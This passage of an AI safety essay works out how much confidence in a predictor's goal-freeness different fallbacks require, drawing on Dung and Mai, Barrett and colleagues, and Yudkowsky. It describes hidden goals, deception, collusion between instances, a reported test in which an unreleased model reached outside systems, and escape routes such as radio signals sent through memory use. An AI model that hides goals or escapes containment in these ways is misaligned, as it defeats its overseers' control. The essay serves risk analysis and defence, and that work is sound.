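| LawZero's 2026 argument, with its guardrail | Close to 1 | About 99.99% |
| Counterfactual oracle that writes free text | Close to 1 | About 99.99% |
| Inability | Close to 1 if the predictor surpasses experts | About 99.99% |
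| Restricted deployment with written explanations | Probably above 0.1 | Above 99.9% |
| Restricted deployment with numbers only | Perhaps near 0.1 | About 99.9% |
| A few questions with short, checked lists of answers | Possibly below 0.01 | Possibly below 99% |

The 2025 argument for the Scientist AI belongs with restricted deployment, because the argument falls back on the system's limited affordances and the system gives explanations. Anthropic's risk reports don't belong in the table because they concern agents and state the risk in words such as "low".

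For LawZero's 2026 theorem, the 99.99% applies to the claim that its two factors are small enough, not to goal-freeness itself. Even then, some risk remains, because a predictor can stay just below the threshold for counting as dangerous. Suppose the harmful event already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and the threshold is 0.7 in log-odds. Such a predictor could double that chance, and the extra 1 in 1,000 would be ten times the target. To keep the extra risk to half the target, the designers would have to lower the threshold to about 0.05. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold usually makes more predictors count as dangerous, which may increase the fraction that must be small for the theorem to help.

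It is hard to say how much confidence in goal-freeness restricted deployment requires, because the argument depends on isolation and on the people who read the answers. Isolation has a poor recent record. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. A predictor is easier to isolate than an agent, but its developer would still need evidence from their own system before claiming a small *f*.

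If the isolation holds and the predictor returns only numbers, it can do harm mainly by understating the risks of compounds. Later animal tests and clinical trials would catch most of the dangerous ones. If the predictor understated the risks of 100 dangerous compounds, and the tests had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 10%. Reasoning like this could support an *f* near 0.1. If the predictor also wrote explanations, *f* would be higher, because they could persuade people to skip a test.

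Checked lists can require less confidence in goal-freeness, but this advantage shrinks as the predictor answers more questions. Suppose the predictor picks one compound from a list of 32, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic despite the reviewers' approval. For a single question, *f* is at most about 0.03%, and 69% confidence in goal-freeness is enough. After 100 questions, each with a new list, *f* could be about 3%, which requires 99.7% confidence.

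A simple circuit that passes one number per question, like the possibly perfect channel in a reactor, could make isolation more reliable, but *f* would still be at least the chance that the permitted numbers do harm.

### Fallbacks that fail when they are needed

Each position on the scale assumes that the developer has estimated *f* for a predictor with hidden goals. Using an overall failure rate instead can greatly understate the risk, as in the earlier example of the human reviewer. If *p* is 1% and a fallback fails 1% of the time overall but 50% of the time when the predictor has hidden goals, the risk is 1 in 200, or 50 times the 1 in 10,000 you would get by multiplying *p* by the overall failure rate.

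If the developer knows only those two overall figures, *f* could be anything from 0 to 1. The fallback might never fail when the predictor has hidden goals, or it might fail in exactly those cases. The developer can therefore conclude only that the probability of both failures is at most 1%, the same as with one leg. Littlewood and Wright are similarly sceptical of claiming 99% confidence from two legs that each justify only 90%. They point out that the two legs of some arguments differ only in who did the work.

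*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the same problem for methods of making AI safe through training and design. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together in 1 of 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten methods is no safer than using one.

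Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven failure modes to find out which methods might fail together. A failure mode is a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share almost all their failure modes. These three methods take few resources to apply to current language models, and all of them add to the same basic training process.

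The Scientist AI does well in this comparison. Dung and Mai consider it and iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, to have the fewest failure modes. They give these reasons for the Scientist AI:

- It should not pretend to share human aims, because such deception arguably requires agency.
- It does not depend on alignment training, so it cannot generalise from that training in dangerous ways.
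- Its training is so different from that of current language models that there is no particular reason to expect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

Their main concern is its "safety tax", or what is given up to make a system safe, because they expect it to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future. They are less sure about capability growth, which they count as a failure mode in the text but mark as unclear in their summary table. Their worry is that agency might emerge in a sufficiently capable system, and that even a system without agency might manipulate people.

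This is encouraging about *p* but not about *f*, because some of the reasons assume that the system has no goals. If it has hidden goals, deception is possible again, and so is collusion between two instances, which Dung and Mai think the absence of agency would plausibly prevent. Their comparison also leaves out monitoring and similar controls, which they consider promising additions because these differ from training methods.

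Dung and Mai argue that a method that rarely fails at the same time as others should often take priority over a more reliable one. The formula supports this. Suppose one fallback fails 5% of the time overall but 50% of the time when the system has hidden goals, while another fails 20% of the time whether or not the system has hidden goals. The first fails a quarter as often overall, but it requires 99.98% confidence in goal-freeness, compared with 99.95% for the second.

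### Doubt about the fallback

A developer may also be unsure whether an estimate of *f* is right. Suppose they are 80% confident that a fallback has an *f* of 0.01, but think there is a 20% chance that it would be useless against hidden goals, with an *f* of 1. The value to use is the average:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208.

The developer then needs about 99.95% confidence in goal-freeness, much closer to the requirement with no fallback than the 99% they might have expected.

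Nearly all of the 0.208 comes from the possibility that the fallback is useless. Making a working fallback reliable enough to fail in only 1 of 1,000 cases would lower the average to just 0.201. Reducing the chance that the fallback is useless from 20% to 2% would lower the average to about 0.03, and the required confidence to about 99.7%. A developer in this position should therefore test whether the fallback works at all against a determined opponent before improving it further.

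Averaging is correct only if doubts about the fallback are unrelated to doubts about goal-freeness. They could easily be related, since a researcher who misunderstands how goals form may also misjudge what a system with goals would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a misunderstanding:

| Situation | Probability | *p* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers understand goals | 80% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
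| They misunderstand them | 20% | 0.002 | 1 |

The misunderstanding alone contributes 0.2 × 0.002, or 4 in 10,000, which is four times the target. Multiplying the average of *p* (0.00048) by the average of *f* (0.208) gives only 1 in 10,000, which makes the predictor appear to meet the target.

### Flaws common to every leg

The misunderstanding in this example is a common cause, because it can defeat the goal-freeness claim and the fallback together. If *c* is the probability that this happens, the total risk is

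*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *f*,

where *p* and *f* now apply only when the shared flaw has not defeated both. The formula has the same form as the one that Littlewood and Rushby derived for reactors. With *f* at 0.01 and the same target, the requirement rises as follows:

| *c* | Confidence required outside the shared flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 99.5% |
| 9 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
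| 10 in 100,000 | 100% |
| More than 10 in 100,000 | No level is enough |

In the misunderstanding example, *c* is 40 in 100,000. More evidence of goal-freeness wouldn't help if it relied on the same mistaken idea of how goals form, and neither would a better fallback designed by the same researchers.

A common cause can also be mundane. Suppose one employee can change both the training data and the network settings, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that an attacker steals that employee's password, gives the predictor a goal and opens a connection for it. Then *c* is five times the target. If the developer divides these permissions between two employees and *c* falls to 1 in 50,000, 99.2% confidence in goal-freeness is enough. That change takes little effort and reduces the risk more than any amount of further research on the predictor could while one password controls both.

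Even carefully chosen combinations of methods may share a flaw. Dung and Mai find the pairing of debate and representation engineering most promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, while representation engineering finds and alters concepts inside a network. In their summary table, the only failure mode the two methods share is dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

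### Whether anyone can justify these probabilities

All these calculations take *p*, *f* and *c* as given. Barrett and colleagues investigated how a developer might justify such numbers, using the cybersecurity safety case by Goemans and colleagues. They examined the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Whether this claim holds depends on how quickly the developer notices the attack, updates the safety case and shuts the system down.

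This small part of the safety case needed seven probabilities, covering the evidence for each step and the reasoning that connects the steps. Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values between 60% and 90%, which multiplied to about 17% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts instead, a more cautious method, gave no confidence. For 95% confidence, each of the seven probabilities had to be about 99.3%, which they consider extremely difficult to achieve.

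An argument for goal-freeness with seven equally doubtful parts would have to meet a stricter requirement. With no fallback, the developer could have at most about a 1 in 70,000 doubt about each part. With *f* at 0.01, the limit would be about 1 in 700, or 99.86% confidence in each part. Even with a very good fallback, the developer would need more confidence than the 99.3% that already looks so hard to reach.

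Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed this method, recognise a reasonable objection to it. Because the method treats every claim as necessary, a longer argument always gets a lower score. If a developer replaces one vague premise with three precise ones, the calculated confidence may fall even though the argument is clearer and the system has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result by hand, but this makes it more subjective.

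The method also leaves out disjunctive arguments, which support the same claim with several different sub-arguments. Barrett and colleagues suggest that these might raise confidence if the sub-arguments rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. But they warn that claims that look separate may depend on the same budget, team and research. In their example, one team might be responsible for noticing an attack, updating the safety case and switching off the system.

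Choosing the initial probabilities is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert judgements, using language models in place of human experts. They argue that this makes estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, and report preliminary evidence that language models can forecast some events as well as people can. But models with similar training could give the same wrong answer every time. There is also no set of advanced predictors with known hidden goals on which to check such forecasts.

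Barrett and colleagues conclude that these probabilities are more useful for "what if" comparisons than as trusted absolute values. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a developer who reports exactly 99.98% confidence in goal-freeness. It is a weaker reason not to calculate how much confidence an argument requires, because the requirement can turn out to be implausibly high even when nobody can say how confident the developer should be.

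### The dispute over fallbacks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, thinks developers should not rely on restraining an AI at all. His non-adversarial principle is that people should design an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI is looking for a way out of its box, the design has failed, even if the AI doesn't find one. He also expects restraint to fail against a more capable mind, which may consider types of escape that its designers never imagined.

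Yudkowsky would still disconnect an AI under development from the internet. He compares this to the containment building around a reactor, which engineers build even though they do not intend the core to melt. He objects to plans that depend on the fallback working.

Defenders of layered safety reply that imperfect fallbacks still reduce risk. Dung and Mai argue that no single method is reliable enough to guard against catastrophic risks, partly because every method depends on fallible people and equipment. They cite Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as supporters of using several layers of protection. In December 2025, OpenAI described its strategy for cybersecurity risks as a "layered safety stack".

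The formula supports part of each position. If *p* is 1%, a fallback with an *f* of 0.5 cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Halving the chance of a catastrophe is clearly worthwhile, so the defenders are right that the developer should add the fallback. But the risk is still 50 times the target, and the fallback lowers the required confidence only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so Yudkowsky is right that the design is not good enough.

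Yudkowsky's claim about more capable minds means that *f* approaches 1 as the predictor improves. If *p* stays at 1% while *f* rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. A developer who accepts this claim should plan as if *f* were 1 and not rely on the fallback for protection.

The claim is convincing for human reviewers, because a more capable predictor can probably mislead them more easily. It is less convincing for a checked list, because greater intelligence does not add answers to the list. But the list works only if the predictor has no other way to affect the world. Yudkowsky mentions that an AI might send radio signals by controlling how it uses its memory, and adds that the real danger is a method nobody has thought of. If there is a 5% chance that such a method exists and the predictor can use it, *f* is at least 0.05, and the developer needs at least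 99.8% confidence in goal-freeness however good the list is.

He also claims that an attempted escape is already a failure. The formula counts an attempt as harmless if the fallback stops it, but leaves out that the attempt is strong evidence of hidden goals. Once the developer has seen it, *p* is close to 1 and the risk of continuing is close to *f*. Even if *f* is 0.01, that risk is a hundred times the target. The developer should therefore shut the predictor down after a clear attempt, even if the fallback stopped it.

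That may be difficult in practice. One doubt Barrett and colleagues give as an example is that staff might not follow a shutdown procedure because decision-makers are under pressure to keep the system online. OpenAI, for instance, had resumed its July tests only a day before its agents reached the internet again.

### What a fallback costs

A fallback usually makes the predictor less useful. Toxicologists may want to know why a compound is dangerous, which they can't learn from a number or a choice from a list. Dung and Mai give the example of a proposal to build only AI systems at the level of 2010. These systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because many people would have strong reasons to build better ones. People would have the same reasons to build something better than a predictor that answers one yes-or-no question a year.

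Better evidence of goal-freeness can let the developer restrict the predictor's output less. If the developer can justify 99.5% confidence, *f* can be at most 0.02, which probably rules out everything in the earlier comparison except checked lists. At 99.9%, *f* can be as high as 0.1, and the predictor might be able to give numerical answers to any question about a compound. Research on goal-freeness is therefore valuable even to a developer who already has a good fallback.

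The cost of fallbacks comes on top of the cost of the predictor itself. Dung and Mai expect private AI companies to be unwilling to pay the Scientist AI's safety tax because they fear falling behind, and think publicly funded projects are better placed to pay it. Adding more fallbacks doesn't solve this problem, even if they are cheap, because the predictor's training method is still expensive.

A fallback can also do harm if developers use it to justify weaker work on goal-freeness. Suppose a developer has reduced *p* to 0.1% and then adds a fallback that they believe has an *f* of 0.01. The estimated risk is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target. To save money, the developer then cuts back on checking the training data and lets *p* rise to 1%. The estimated risk is now 1 in 10,000, which still meets the target.

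If *f* is actually 0.5, the risk is 1 in 200. Without the fallback, the developer would have kept *p* at 0.1% and the risk would have been 1 in 1,000, so adding the fallback made the predictor five times as dangerous. In general, adding a fallback increases the risk whenever the factor by which *p* rises, multiplied by the true *f*, is greater than 1.

One way to prevent this is to set a minimum confidence in goal-freeness that does not depend on the fallback. If the developer insisted on 99.9% even where the formula allowed 99%, the same mistake about *f* would lead to a risk of 1 in 2,000 (5 times the target) instead of 1 in 200 (50 times the target). Similarly, British nuclear inspectors expect both legs of the argument for a computer-based safety system, however strong one of them is.
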